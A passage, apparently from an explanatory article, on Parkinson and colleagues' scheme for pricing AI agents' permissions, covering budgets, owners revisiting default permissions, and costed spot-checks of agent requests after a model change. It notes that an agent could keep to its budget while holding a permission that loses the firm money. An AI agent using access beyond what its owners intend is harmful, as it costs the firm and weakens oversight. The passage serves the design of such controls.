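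Parkinson and colleagues think an agent could handle such prices more easily than a person, but they haven't shown this. They stress that their prices are neither probabilities of compromise nor estimates of loss. An agent might stay within its budget while holding a permission that loses the firm money, so the budget can't replace the calculation.

Their system does help with this by prompting owners to reconsider an agent's default permissions when the agent repeatedly borrows the same permission for legitimate work. If the advice firm's agent needed a second client's file 100 times a day instead of the expected 50, the labour saving would double and the firm should redo the calculation. It should also redo it when it connects a new tool. When it adopts a new model, the firm should run another week of full checks on field changes, at a cost of $833, before going back to checking 20 requests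 a day.
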